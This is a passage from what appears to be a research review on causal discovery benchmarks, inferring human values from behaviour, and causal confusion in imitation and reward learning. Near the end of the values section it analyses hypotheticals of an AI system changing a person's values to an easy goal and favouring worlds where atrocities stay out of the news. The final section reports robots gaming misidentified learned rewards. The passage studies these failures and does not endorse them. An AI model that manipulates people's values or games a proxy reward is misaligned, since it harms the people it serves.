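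Gene editing now allows interventions on a much larger scale. Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues (2022) built *CausalBench* from two such experiments. Biologists used CRISPR to reduce the activity of one gene per cell, then measured the activity of many genes in that cell. One experiment targeted 622 genes in leukaemia cells, and the other targeted 383 genes in retinal cells. Each data set contains about 163,000 cells, including more than 10,000 in which no gene was targeted.

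Nobody knows the true graph for either kind of cell, so the benchmark uses two main scores to compare an algorithm's arrows with the effects of knockdowns in a held-out fifth of the data.

- The average shift measures how much the activity of B changes when A is knocked down, averaged over all the arrows A → B in the output. Higher is better. (The measure is the Wasserstein distance. If a knockdown lowered B by 0.5 in every cell, the distance would be 0.5.)
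- The false omission rate starts from random pairs where the output has no path from A to B. It is the share of these pairs in which knocking down A nevertheless changes B significantly. Lower is better, but because the test has a 5% error rate, even a perfect graph would score about 5%.

Interventions did not help in the first round of tests, although in theory they should. GES, an algorithm that adds and removes arrows to improve a score, uses only cells without knockdowns, while its extension GIES uses the knockdowns as well. Of the 12 methods tested, GES ranked 5th and GIES 7th on the leukaemia cells, and GES ranked 11th and GIES 12th on the retinal cells. The top method on the retinal cells was Reisach and colleagues' naive program, which sorts variables by variance.

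The algorithms performed poorly partly because most of them could not handle all the genes at once. Chevalley and colleagues therefore split the genes into groups and ran the algorithms on each group. This turns genes in other groups into hidden variables, which many of the algorithms assume do not exist. The cells also violate other assumptions. Genes regulate each other in loops, and biologists measure cells at different stages of growth, so the growth stage can act as a hidden common cause. The result therefore shows that existing programs made poor use of the interventions, but leaves open how much information a better program could extract from them.

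A public competition in 2023 produced programs that did use them. The competition report, *The CausalBench challenge* (Chevalley, Sackett-Sanders and colleagues, 2023), gives these scores for the leukaemia cells, among others.

| Method | Uses knockdowns | Average shift | False omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRNBoost | No | 0.133 | 12.6% |
| Sorting by variance | No | 0.171 | 18.4% |
| GIES | Yes | 0.155 | 18.3% |
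| DCDI-G | Yes | 0.183 | 18.2% |
| SparseRC | Yes | 0.357 | 16.5% |
| Mean Difference, 5,000 arrows | Yes | 0.442 | 14.3% |
| Mean Difference, 1,000 arrows | Yes | 0.590 | 17.0% |

For each pair of genes A and B, Mean Difference subtracts B's average activity in untouched cells from its average in cells where A is knocked down, and it reports the pairs with the largest differences. This is hardly causal discovery, since the method just reads off the results of an experiment. It will do well on the benchmark because the benchmark scores those pairs by how much B shifts in other cells with the same knockdown, which is a repeat of that experiment.

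The scores also do not separate direct from indirect effects. If A affects C only through B, knocking down A still changes C, so a false arrow A → C counts as a success. Chevalley and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the leading methods work poorly on genes that nobody has knocked down. SparseRC, which fits a linear causal graph to all the genes together, is a better test of whether interventions help causal discovery. It trailed the leading methods when every knockdown was available, but came second on both data sets when only a quarter of them were. It also clearly beat the older causal methods. Methods given interventional data can therefore now outperform those without it, though most of the advantage comes from measuring effects directly.

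### The same methods on simulated and real cells

Sprengel and Velten (2026) ran several of these methods on both kinds of data in *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference*. Their simulator models how genes raise and lower each other's activity over time. They scored the results with F0.5, a version of the F1 score that gives more weight to avoiding false arrows. For networks of ten genes, with a knockdown of every gene, the averages were:

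| Method | F0.5 in simulation |
|---|---|
| AVICI, a neural network pretrained on simulated systems | 0.92 |
| DCDI | 0.90 |
| Mean Difference | 0.80 |
| GIES | 0.76 |
| GRNBoost2, which makes no explicit use of the knockdowns | 0.53 |

Here interventions helped as the theory predicts, and the two most sophisticated methods did best. But both lost much of their accuracy when Sprengel and Velten added the kind of measurement noise found in real gene data, where many readings are zero even though the gene is active. With 40 genes and this noise, Mean Difference did best.

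Sprengel and Velten then used an experiment on melanoma cells with knockouts of 221 genes. There were 160 cells per knockout on average, but as few as three for some genes. The true graph is unknown, so they checked whether the methods agreed. They measured the overlap between two graphs by dividing the number of arrows the graphs share by the number that appear in either. On 40 genes chosen for their good data, the highest overlap was 28%, between two versions of DCDI. On all 221 genes, no two methods overlapped by more than 4.8%. At that rate, two graphs with 100 arrows each would share about nine, so at most one of the methods' graphs can be close to the truth.

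Mean Difference again scored highest at predicting which genes respond to a knockout, while many other methods scored close to random guessing. Most methods did correctly place a group of immune genes downstream of STAT1, a well-studied gene that had strong effects in this experiment. But GIES inferred that some of these genes were causes of STAT1, even though its data included cells in which STAT1 had been knocked out.

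Neural networks trained on past experiments might supply the missing interventions. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* added predicted knockdowns to real data and found that the best methods from the CausalBench competition then had a lower false omission rate. In *Virtual Cell Models Inflate Perturbation Effect Sizes*, Alwani and Wang ran four discovery algorithms on predictions from four such neural networks and found that the predictions exaggerate effects and undermine the recovery of gene networks. The studies used different neural networks and measures, and both findings could hold, since a graph can omit fewer effects while getting more of the direct arrows wrong.

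### Machines built to have known causes

The true causal graph of a cell is uncertain. *The Causal Chambers* (Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann, 2024) describes two computer-controlled devices built to avoid this problem. In the wind tunnel, two fans push air past pressure sensors, and the computer can set 21 of the 32 variables, such as the power of each fan. In the light tunnel, a coloured lamp shines through two rotating polarising filters onto light sensors, and the computer can set 32 of the 41 variables. Gamella and colleagues worked out the causal graphs from physics and from experiments they designed, then checked them with randomised experiments.

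The arrows in these graphs are well established, but there could still be effects too weak to detect where no arrow is drawn. Some variables also have hidden common causes. For example, the air pressure outside the wind tunnel affects all of its pressure sensors.

The first tests used three methods.

| Method | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GES | 10,000 passive observations of the light tunnel | Found the strong linear effects of the lamp, but struggled with the filters and with some small extra lights |
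| UT-IGSP | The same, plus 1,000 observations from each of several interventions, with the targets not given | Much the same as GES |
| PCMCI+ | 10,000 observations of the wind tunnel over time | Missed most arrows, and did about as well as random guessing |

The failures of GES and UT-IGSP are consistent with their use of tests or scores designed for linear relationships. UT-IGSP failed even though Gamella and colleagues reported its results for the settings that came closest to the true graph, which an ordinary user couldn't pick without already knowing that graph. The failure of PCMCI+ is more worrying, because the data matched the conditions it was designed for.

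The filters show how an independence test can miss a real cause. The share of light that gets through both filters is proportional to cos²(θ₁ − θ₂), where θ₁ and θ₂ are the filters' angles. If θ₂ is equally likely to take any value over half a turn, θ₁ alone gives no information about the brightness, even though turning either filter changes it. If both angles vary this way, the PC algorithm would delete the arrows from both angles to the brightness in its first round of tests. This violates faithfulness without any fine-tuning of coefficients. Experimenters can also violate faithfulness deliberately in the wind tunnel, by using a controller that adjusts the fans to hold the pressure steady.

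Gamella and colleagues also compared real and simulated data by testing whether a program could recover the cos² formula from light readings. On simulated readings with Gaussian noise, the program found the right formula in every run. On real readings from the tunnel, it returned different formulas depending on its random starting point, and they all fitted about equally well.

Later work has used the chambers for harder tasks. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025) tested whether methods for recovering hidden variables could find the settings of a light tunnel from its images and sensor readings. None of the methods recovered them, and most also failed on a simpler simulated version. *Beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) tested methods for tracing a disturbance in the light tunnel to the variable responsible. One existing method, RCG, scored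 100% across 52 cases when that variable was in the data. When the variable was hidden, the correct answer was instead the set of variables it directly affects, and RCG's score fell by 50 points. The paper's own method scored 88% and 87% in the two conditions, but only 63% in cases with several variables to find. So methods can handle hidden causes better than they usually do, at least on this narrower task and in a device with 38 variables.

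Gamella and colleagues warn that good results on a chamber may not carry over to larger systems, because the need for a known graph keeps the devices small. Failure is more informative, because a method that cannot recover the workings of a lamp and two filters from 10,000 clean observations is unlikely to do better on a messier system with the same kinds of relationships.

### Checking for contradictions

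Faller and colleagues propose a check that needs no known graph. The analyst runs an algorithm on several overlapping subsets of the variables and asks whether a single causal model could explain all of its outputs.

Suppose the PC algorithm analyses exercise, sleep and street noise. It finds that exercise and noise are independent and that both are correlated with sleep, so it makes sleep a collider, with an arrow from exercise to sleep. It then analyses exercise, sleep and distance to the nearest gym. Distance affects exercise, so it should also be correlated with sleep, but some other influence cancels the correlation. PC now makes exercise the collider, with an arrow from sleep to exercise. The two graphs contradict each other, so at least one is wrong. Collecting data on more people would not expose the error, because the cancellation is a feature of the population.

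If an algorithm's assumptions hold for every subset of the variables and the sample is large enough, the graphs it produces will be compatible. A contradiction between them therefore means that an assumption is false or the sample is too small. The graph for the full set of variables may still be correct, since the error may be in one of the smaller graphs.

Faller and colleagues tested whether more contradiction goes with more error by simulating 100 data sets that met the assumptions of RCD, an algorithm for linear systems with non-Gaussian noise and possible hidden causes. Contradictions were common even in these data sets. The more an algorithm's outputs contradicted each other, the further its full graph tended to be from the truth, with a correlation of 0.52 after adjusting for the density of the true graph. Choosing between two settings of the algorithm with this check gave the better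 graph, or one equally good, in 72% of cases. On the Sachs data, the outputs with the fewest contradictions were the closest to the accepted graph.

An algorithm can pass the check with an incorrect graph if its errors are consistent. Faller and colleagues describe a program that orders variables by their entropy (a measure of how unpredictable each one is), draws an arrow from every earlier variable to every later one, and adds a hidden common cause for every pair. A variable's entropy does not depend on which others are in the data, so the order never changes and the graphs are always compatible, whatever the true causes are. Sorting by variance would give equally stable directions. A hidden common cause can also produce the same false arrow each time if it affects every subset in the same way.

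Faller and colleagues argue that passing the test is still good evidence when the algorithm could easily have failed. In some cases, the graphs it produces for smaller subsets of the variables allow only one joint distribution for all of them, which the analyst can check against the data. Passing is weaker evidence when the algorithm's output contains few definite claims. There is no established score above which a graph is safe to use.

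### How people differ from cells and devices

The gene experiments are about as favourable as real data get for a system this complex. Researchers intervened on hundreds of variables, one at a time, in cells of a single type. With people, researchers can randomise what someone reads or is offered in an afternoon, but rarely their upbringing, religion, friendships or career. Mean Difference, the most reliable method on real cells, needs an experiment on each proposed cause, so it cannot be used for causes that nobody can randomise. To study those causes, researchers would have to rely on the methods that did worst on cells.

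Pooling data is also harder to justify for people than for cells. Cells of one type are similar enough that researchers can estimate one knockout's effect from 160 of them. People differ in their histories and possibly in their causal graphs, so a graph fitted to a whole population may describe few of its members. Ni reviews methods that address this by learning a family of graphs across individuals, but these methods need further assumptions about how the graphs vary.

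Researchers can question the same person many times and under different conditions, whereas biologists can measure each cell only once because sequencing destroys it. But people remember earlier questions and may change their answers because of them, while a light sensor's readings do not depend on how often someone has checked it. Some of the difficulties with cells, such as the false zeros, also come from the measuring technology and have no exact counterpart in a survey. Researchers therefore cannot use the poor results on cells to predict how badly the same algorithms would do on people. But those results show that high scores in simulation are weak grounds for trusting the algorithms on people, where researchers have fewer interventions with which to catch mistakes.

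## Theorems on inferring values from behaviour

Researchers can record a person's purchases, votes and answers to questions, but not what she values. In a causal graph, her values are therefore a hidden variable that researchers have to infer from her behaviour. This is harder than inferring an ordinary hidden cause, because her beliefs, habits and mistakes also affect her behaviour, and most of these are hidden too.

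The best-studied method is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which searches for a reward function that would explain a person's behaviour. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which searches for behaviour that scores well on a given reward function. IRL summarises the person's behaviour as a policy, a rule that gives their action in every situation.

Inferring a reward function from a policy requires a model of how rewards lead to actions. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) name the three most common models. The first assumes people always act optimally. The second, Boltzmann rationality, assumes they make random mistakes, most often when the options are close in value. The third, causal entropy maximisation, is a variant in which people also favour varied behaviour. Skalse and Abate point out that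 real behaviour is much more complex than any of these models.

### Ambiguities that remain when people act optimally

Even if someone always acts optimally, her behaviour in a single environment fits infinitely many reward functions. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish a harmless reason for this from a more serious one. The harmless reason is that adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by a positive number, changes no choice in any environment. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four outcomes lead to the same behaviour as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

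More seriously, one environment may not offer the choices needed to tell two reward functions apart. Suppose someone in a maze always takes the shortest path to room x. She might value only x, or also value room y a little and pass through it whenever it lies on a shortest path. Moving the walls can distinguish these possibilities. If she goes to y when it is 4 steps away and x is 11 steps away, y matters to her, and the distances indicate how much.

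Amin and Singh prove that a small number of environments is enough if researchers can design them freely. The procedure has two stages.

1. Find the best and worst outcomes by offering choices between pairs. One experiment can test many pairs at once, so each experiment halves the number of candidates.
2. Offer a choice between each remaining outcome and a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst. Adjust the odds until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent between an outcome and a 70% chance of the best, its reward is 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.

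For 16 outcomes, this method finds every reward to within 0.01 in about 15 experiments: four for the best outcome, four for the worst and seven to adjust the odds. With only one environment, the errors can be large. In simulated mazes with rewards of up to 10, the largest error averaged more than 5 even with the best single-maze method that Amin and Singh tried.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which changes to a reward function leave each kind of data the same. One such change, potential shaping, gives a bonus for reaching some situations and takes it back later. Suppose a reward loses 10% of its value with each period of delay, and a person gets 9 extra points for entering a park, loses 1 for each further period there and loses 10 for leaving. Valued at the moment she enters,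 these amounts add up to zero however long she stays, so they affect none of her choices.

Another change shifts reward between the possible results of an uncertain action. Suppose a vending machine has one button, which gives tea or coffee with equal probability. Ann gets a reward of 1 from either drink, while Ben gets 2 from tea and 0 from coffee. If the alternative is water, which gives each of them 0.5, both press the button, because its average reward is 1 for each of them. If the machine runs out of tea, Ann will still press the button but Ben will not.

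Neither change matters if an AI system only has to act well in the environment where it learned the reward function. But Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of the vending machine problem. When an action's consequences change, a reward function that fits all the earlier behaviour can be wrong about that action by any amount. The proof allows the reward to depend on the situation, the action and the result together. If Ben's reward depended only on the drink, letting him choose between tea and coffee would reveal his preference.

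Random mistakes can make behaviour more informative. Suppose someone is Boltzmann-rational with a known level of noise. If she chooses one sequence of events over another 73% of the time, the difference in reward is 1 unit, and if she chooses it 88% of the time, the difference is 2. If she never made mistakes, her choices would reveal only how she ranks the sequences. But we can infer the size of the differences this way only if her mistakes follow the assumed formula exactly.

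### Separating what people want from how they plan

These results assume that the analyst knows how rewards lead to actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is her reward function and p is her planner, a function that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her rationality and all her biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy:

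π = p(R)

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows a person's whole policy, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation, so more observation would add nothing. Even then, every reward function is compatible with every policy.

To prove this, take any policy π and any reward function R, and let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π, so the pair (p, R) explains the behaviour perfectly.

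For example, suppose a restaurant offers Maya cake or salad, and she takes the cake. Each row of this table explains her choice.

| Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | What an AI system should serve her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy: takes the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Cake |
| Anti-greedy: takes the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Salad |
| Indifferent: takes cake whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Either |
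| Impulsive: overrates sweet food by 0.8 | 0.3 | 1 | Salad |

The greedy, anti-greedy and indifferent planners can each explain any policy when paired with a suitable reward function. For the greedy planner, that function gives 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else. For the anti-greedy planner, it gives −1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. For the indifferent planner, every reward is zero.

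Watching Maya in more restaurants would not rule out any of these three explanations, because each can be extended to match whatever she does there. Amin and Singh's procedure avoids the problem only by assuming that she acts optimally. If she were anti-greedy, it would rank her preferences in reverse order.

An AI system that knew nothing about Maya's planner could do little to limit its worst-case loss. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, serving cake could give her 2 less reward than serving salad, or the reverse. Choosing by coin toss reduces the worst expected loss to 1, and no other strategy does better. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result, which Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. Whatever policy an AI system follows, some reward function makes its expected loss at least half of the largest loss possible. The reward function that produces this worst case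 may be implausible, but behaviour alone cannot rule it out.

### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

Scientists often choose the simplest theory that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner–reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. They show that the absurd explanations of a person's behaviour are among the simplest.

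1. Take the simplest pair (p, R) that fits the policy.
2. Add a short instruction to apply p to R. The program now produces the policy π.
3. Add another short instruction that turns π into the greedy, anti-greedy or indifferent explanation.

Each absurd explanation is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest one. A reward function and its opposite can't be told apart by simplicity either. If −p is the planner that reverses the sign of every reward and then applies p, then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. Reversing both signs in the true pair gives another pair of about the same length, in which the person wants the opposite of what she wants in the true one.

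Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, though they do not prove it, that the true pair is more complex than the absurd ones. It has to include how much of each decision is due to bias, and the policy does not contain that information. For example, psychologists have found that making people think about the last digits of their social security number changes how much they will pay for chocolate or wine, and that the effect seems stronger for chocolate. A correct planner would have to separate how much of each price comes from this effect and how much comes from liking the product.

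The theorem allows small differences in length between explanations, and these could matter. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so an explanation that is 10 bits shorter than another is about 1,000 times as probable. But which explanation is shorter depends on the programming language. Choosing a language that favours sensible explanations would add an assumption about people that did not come from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann show that also counting a program's running time does not solve the problem.

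### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about rewards or planners that observation cannot establish. People already make such assumptions whenever they judge one another's wishes and mistakes, and their judgements often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they did not learn from behaviour alone.

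Even a modest assumption can make behaviour informative about values. Suppose Maya orders salad when she chooses a week ahead but takes cake when it is in front of her. If her only possible bias is giving too much weight to the present, her advance choice shows what she prefers, and the difference between the two choices shows how strong the bias is. Armstrong and Mindermann mention earlier work that infers preferences together with specific biases like this one.

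Nearly everyone would accept an assumption that rules out the anti-greedy planner. Choosing assumptions is harder when sensible observers disagree, for example about whether Maya gave in to temptation or simply wanted cake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about the rational answer to a standard puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. In such cases, the values an AI system infers will depend on whose assumptions its designers use.

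The choice of assumptions matters even more if the system can influence the person. Suppose it could change Maya so that she pursued a very easy goal. Her later behaviour could be explained by her now truly valuing this goal, or by the system having overridden what she values. Say the easy goal is worth 100 if she truly values it, her original goals are worth at most 2, and changing her would leave them at 0. A system that gives the first explanation a probability of 5% would expect a value of 5 from changing her and at most 2 from leaving her alone.

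### Predicting an agent whose goal is known

Researchers who know an agent's goal may still be unable to predict what it will do in new circumstances, because they do not know what it believes. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how far past behaviour narrows the possibilities. They assume that the agent has an internal causal model, picks the action with the best expected result under that model, and has learned the true effects of its actions in its original environment.

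The main example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments. In training, 40% of patients had healthy blood pressure. Among these patients, treatment 1 always worked and treatment 0 worked half the time. Doctors now want to use the system on patients who take a second drug that gives everyone healthy blood pressure. Which treatment will it choose?

| Treatment | Successes among patients who already had healthy blood pressure, as a share of all patients | Possible success rate once everyone has it |
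|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% to 80% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% to 100% |

The ranges are wide because the training data don't show how the other 60% would respond with healthy blood pressure. In the system's model, treatment 1 might be ahead, 80% to 20%, or treatment 0 might be ahead, 80% to 40%. Both models match everything the system observed in training, so researchers cannot rule out either treatment as the system's choice.

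The agent's past behaviour could rule out treatment 0 if more of the original patients had had healthy blood pressure. With the same success rates among those patients, their share would have to be more than two thirds. Bellot and colleagues give a general formula for when an action can be ruled out, and show that observing the agent in several environments can rule out more actions. But if the agent knows only that some part of its environment has changed, and not how, its past behaviour rules out no actions.

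We can also infer little from an agent's behaviour about whether it regards its own decisions as fair, in the sense that a person would have fared equally well as a member of another group. Bellot and colleagues prove that any behaviour is consistent both with an agent that believes its decisions are perfectly fair and with one that believes they are far from fair.

All these bounds assume that researchers can observe the quantity the agent is trying to maximise. If the agent might be pursuing something else, researchers can't rule anything out without an assumption about how its real goal relates to the recorded one. In the medical example, the advantage of treatment 1 could originally be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. Suppose instead that the system has its own notion of health, and that patients who are healthy by the recorded measure are at least 90% likely to be healthy by this notion. The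 range then widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. The same problem always arises with human values, because nobody records a person's true reward.

### Upbringing, values and two choices

Suppose upbringing affects a person's values, which affect two of her choices, such as what job she takes and how many children she has. In another structure, upbringing affects each choice directly, by opening certain careers and setting an example of family size, and a hidden temperament also affects both choices. The two structures reduce to the same mDAG, so no experiment on upbringing and the two choices can distinguish them. Even if researchers could assign upbringings at random and record every choice, they could not show that upbringing works by changing what people want.

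Assuming that values take a more restricted form would change this. If people had only two possible sets of values, the straight-line test for a two-valued hidden variable could rule out the first structure, given data on three or more upbringings. If values were a single number with linear effects, researchers could add a third choice and check the tetrad constraint, treating upbringing as the fourth measurement. But researchers cannot establish either assumption from behaviour, and both seem too restrictive for something as varied as human values.

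### When success hides the cause

People often act to keep something the way they want it, and this can break the faithfulness assumption. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, studies controllers, systems such as thermostats that hold a variable near a target despite outside disturbances. In the simplest of his simulations, the equations are

rate of change of heating = k × (target − temperature)

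temperature = heating + weather

With a constant target and a fast controller, the simulated correlations were as follows.

| Pair | Direct effect? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Heating and temperature | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Weather and temperature | Yes | 0.043 |
| Weather and heating | No, only through temperature | −0.999 |

Kennaway treats correlations below about 0.05 in these runs as indistinguishable from zero. The PC algorithm, if it tested independence by correlation, would therefore leave temperature unconnected and draw a line between weather and heating, which have no direct connection. The controller keeps adjusting the heating until it offsets the weather, so the usual defence of faithfulness, that exact cancellation would be a coincidence, fails here. Neither changing the coefficients nor recording for longer restores the correlations.

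The room's temperature stays uncorrelated with the weather because someone wants the room warm. Her wish is essential to the explanation, but it cannot correlate with anything while it stays constant. When Kennaway let the target vary, its correlation with temperature was 0.998. So if researchers know that someone controls a variable well, its level is a good guide to what she wants, but it is hard to find out which variables she controls.

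Kennaway describes a test for whether a variable is being controlled. Researchers disturb the variable in a way they expect to change it. If it barely moves, something is probably holding it steady, and they look for whatever changed to compensate. The disturbance must be small enough for the controller to handle, and the results can mislead anyone who doesn't know there is a controller. For example, a candle placed beside a thermostat makes the rest of the room colder, which might suggest that the furnace can detect candles.

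These results come from simulated controllers that work very well. People control few things as tightly as a thermostat controls temperature, and looser control would leave correlations that a large sample could detect. Kennaway argues that controllers are everywhere in the life and social sciences, but the simulations do not show how much of human behaviour resembles them.

### Models that predict well but get values wrong

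An analyst's model of human planning will probably be at least slightly wrong. Steinhardt explains in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* why such a model can predict well and still not recover the hidden variable. Fitting a correct model to enough data recovers that variable under suitable technical conditions. When the model is wrong, the fitted variable may be whatever makes the predictions work, so a variable labelled "utility" may not represent what the person wants.

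Steinhardt gives the example of a model that predicts which drinks people buy but omits the outdoor temperature. Suppose half the days are warm, and 80% of customers choose a cold drink on warm days and 20% on cool days. The model correctly predicts that half of all customers choose cold drinks, but it may infer that customers are indifferent, although few are on any given day. If most of the warm days fell on weekends, the model might instead infer that people prefer cold drinks at weekends. More data from the same period would not correct either mistake, and both would lead to bad predictions for a heatwave. Steinhardt and Evans add that parts of IRL other than the model of human bias can be wrong in similar ways.

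As a partial remedy, Steinhardt proposes judging a model by its predictions in many different situations, including ones that researchers create. This would expose the errors about drinks. But Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd explanations predict the same actions as the true one in every situation, so they would pass any such test.

### Values about things nobody observes

Even for a perfectly rational person, behaviour can leave some values completely undetermined. John Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* that people value things in the world, not just what they see of it. A woman might want a friend who disappeared ten years ago to be living happily, although she will never find out whether he is and can do nothing about it.

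Suppose her reward is f(a) + wZ, where a is her action, Z is the friend's happiness and w is how much she cares about it. If her actions cannot affect Z, the expected value of wZ is the same whatever she does, so she will make the same choices whether w is 0 or 1,000. An AI system therefore has to predict the rest of a person's values from the limited sample that her actions can reveal, a task De Font-Reaulx calls the value generalization problem in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*.

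When people can affect the things they care about, they act on their estimates of those things, and an AI system may learn to satisfy those estimates rather than the things themselves. Wentworth imagines a system that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. She ranks worlds low if she notices mass graves in news photographs. The system might then favour worlds where mass killings stay out of the news.

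Wentworth also thinks the problem is worse than Steinhardt suggests. A designer can improve the AI system's model, but the things a person values are variables in her model of the world, which may be wrong. If she wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, nothing in an accurate model corresponds to what she wants. If the system adopts her model instead, it will make worse predictions. Many concepts are less troublesome. Wentworth notes that even an alien could recognise the pattern people call a tree, because examining one tree helps predict what others are like.

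Some values also depend on history. Who rightfully owns a house depends on how it changed hands, but the only trace of that today may be an entry in a register. If all the entries in an AI system's training data were correct, "rightful owner" and "registered owner" would fit the data equally well, even though the two can differ when someone forges an entry.

### Varied environments, stated reasons and brain data

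More varied environments solve the problem that Amin and Singh describe, tighten Bellot and colleagues' bounds, and can expose errors like the one about cold drinks. They cannot separate the planner from the reward on their own, because the policy in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem already covers every environment. They help with this only when combined with an assumption that restricts the planner, such as that Maya's only bias is impatience.

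Asking people for their reasons can reveal concerns that their other actions never could, such as the happiness of a lost friend, but what people say is also behaviour. An anti-greedy planner could make someone state the opposite of what she wants, just as it makes her choose the opposite. Using her statements as evidence requires assuming that she is usually honest and knows what she wants. This assumption is reasonable but not always safe. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's reports of their values can change with the order of the questions, and that people often fail to see their own biases.

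Brain data could do more, because they show how someone reaches a decision as well as what she decides. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who has strong cards and faces a confident opponent, Bob. She calls, meaning she matches his bet. She may want to win money and expect to win because her cards are strong. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and expect to lose because he seems confident. Her action in this hand is the same either way, but if Alice were a computer program, reading the code could show which calculation she had made.

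Reading the code works only if variables with names like "chance of winning" mean what they appear to mean, and a brain has no such labels. Passive brain recordings, like other raw measurements, may fit many different sets of hidden variables. Suppose researchers nevertheless find a signal that rises when someone sees an option she is about to choose. If stimulating it changes her choices, they can reject any planner that doesn't use the signal. But they still have to assume that a high signal means she wants the option, because the same recordings also fit a planner that chooses what she least wants. They also have to decide which signals count as values. A smoker's brain might contain both a craving for cigarettes and a wish to be rid of the craving, and a complete map of the brain could show how each affects his behaviour without showing which one an AI system should help him satisfy.

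## Experiments on reward models and preference data

Developers of AI systems already infer people's preferences from their choices on a large scale. They show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict the choices. They then use reinforcement learning to adjust a language model so that its answers score highly. If the reward model relies on features that weren't the reason people preferred certain answers, the language model may learn to produce answers they don't want.

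### How a reward model learns from comparisons

For a prompt x and an answer y, the reward model outputs a score r(x, y). Developers usually assume that people choose between two answers according to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(a person prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ)

Training a reward model on pairwise comparisons assumes Boltzmann rationality with two options. For each comparison, the training penalty is −log σ(d), where d is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's. The penalty is 0.13 if the preferred answer leads by 2 and 2.13 if it trails by 2. Adding the same amount to both scores leaves d unchanged, so comparisons can only determine differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt.

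The penalty depends only on how well the model predicts choices, so the model can use any feature that accompanies the preferred answers. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough for toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the person always prefers the large one. A reward model that scores redness fits these data perfectly, but it will later favour a small red box over a large blue one. Size affects the preference, while colour accompanies size only because of how someone set up the comparisons. The task is to use data in which many features occur together to find out which of them affect preferences.

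### Early experiments on imitation and preferences

Researchers first studied this problem in programs that copy an expert. Suppose a network learns to drive from recordings that show the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network may learn to brake only when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) point out in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* that giving such a network more information can make it drive worse.

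"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" cites a driving-simulator experiment that compared two networks, one of which also received the car's recent path. That network predicted the expert's actions in new recordings better than the other (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better). But when the networks drove, the one with the path averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4 and covered about half the distance. Testing on new recordings of the expert could not reveal its reliance on the path, because the path still predicted the expert's actions in them.

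De Haan and colleagues propose training a single network that can base its actions on any subset of its inputs. With n inputs, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. Their method chooses among these sets either by querying the expert in situations where the sets lead to different actions, or by running the network with different sets and comparing the results.

Later work mostly treats special cases. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses the habit of repeating the previous action, using a method that needs no further interaction with the environment. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) vary the system's starting state and prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides an input that affects the expert. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*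 (2026) describes the problem as a continuing risk. Each form of the problem has required either its own fix or repeatedly consulting an expert, which is expensive, and nobody has shown that a fix for one form works for another. Researchers also disagree about whether to call the problem causal confusion or a shift in the situations the program encounters once it acts on its own.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found the same problem in reward models. They trained models for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 comparisons each, then trained robots to maximise the learned rewards.

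| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Robot's success with the learned reward | Robot's success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In most of the feeding data, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The model learned to reward a lower value of the spoon's position minus the mouth's, instead of a smaller distance between them, so the robot scored even better by moving the spoon behind the patient's head. In all three tasks, the failing robot scored higher on the learned reward than the successful one, so poor training of the robot can't explain the failures. Human inconsistency can't explain them either, because the preferences came from a formula.

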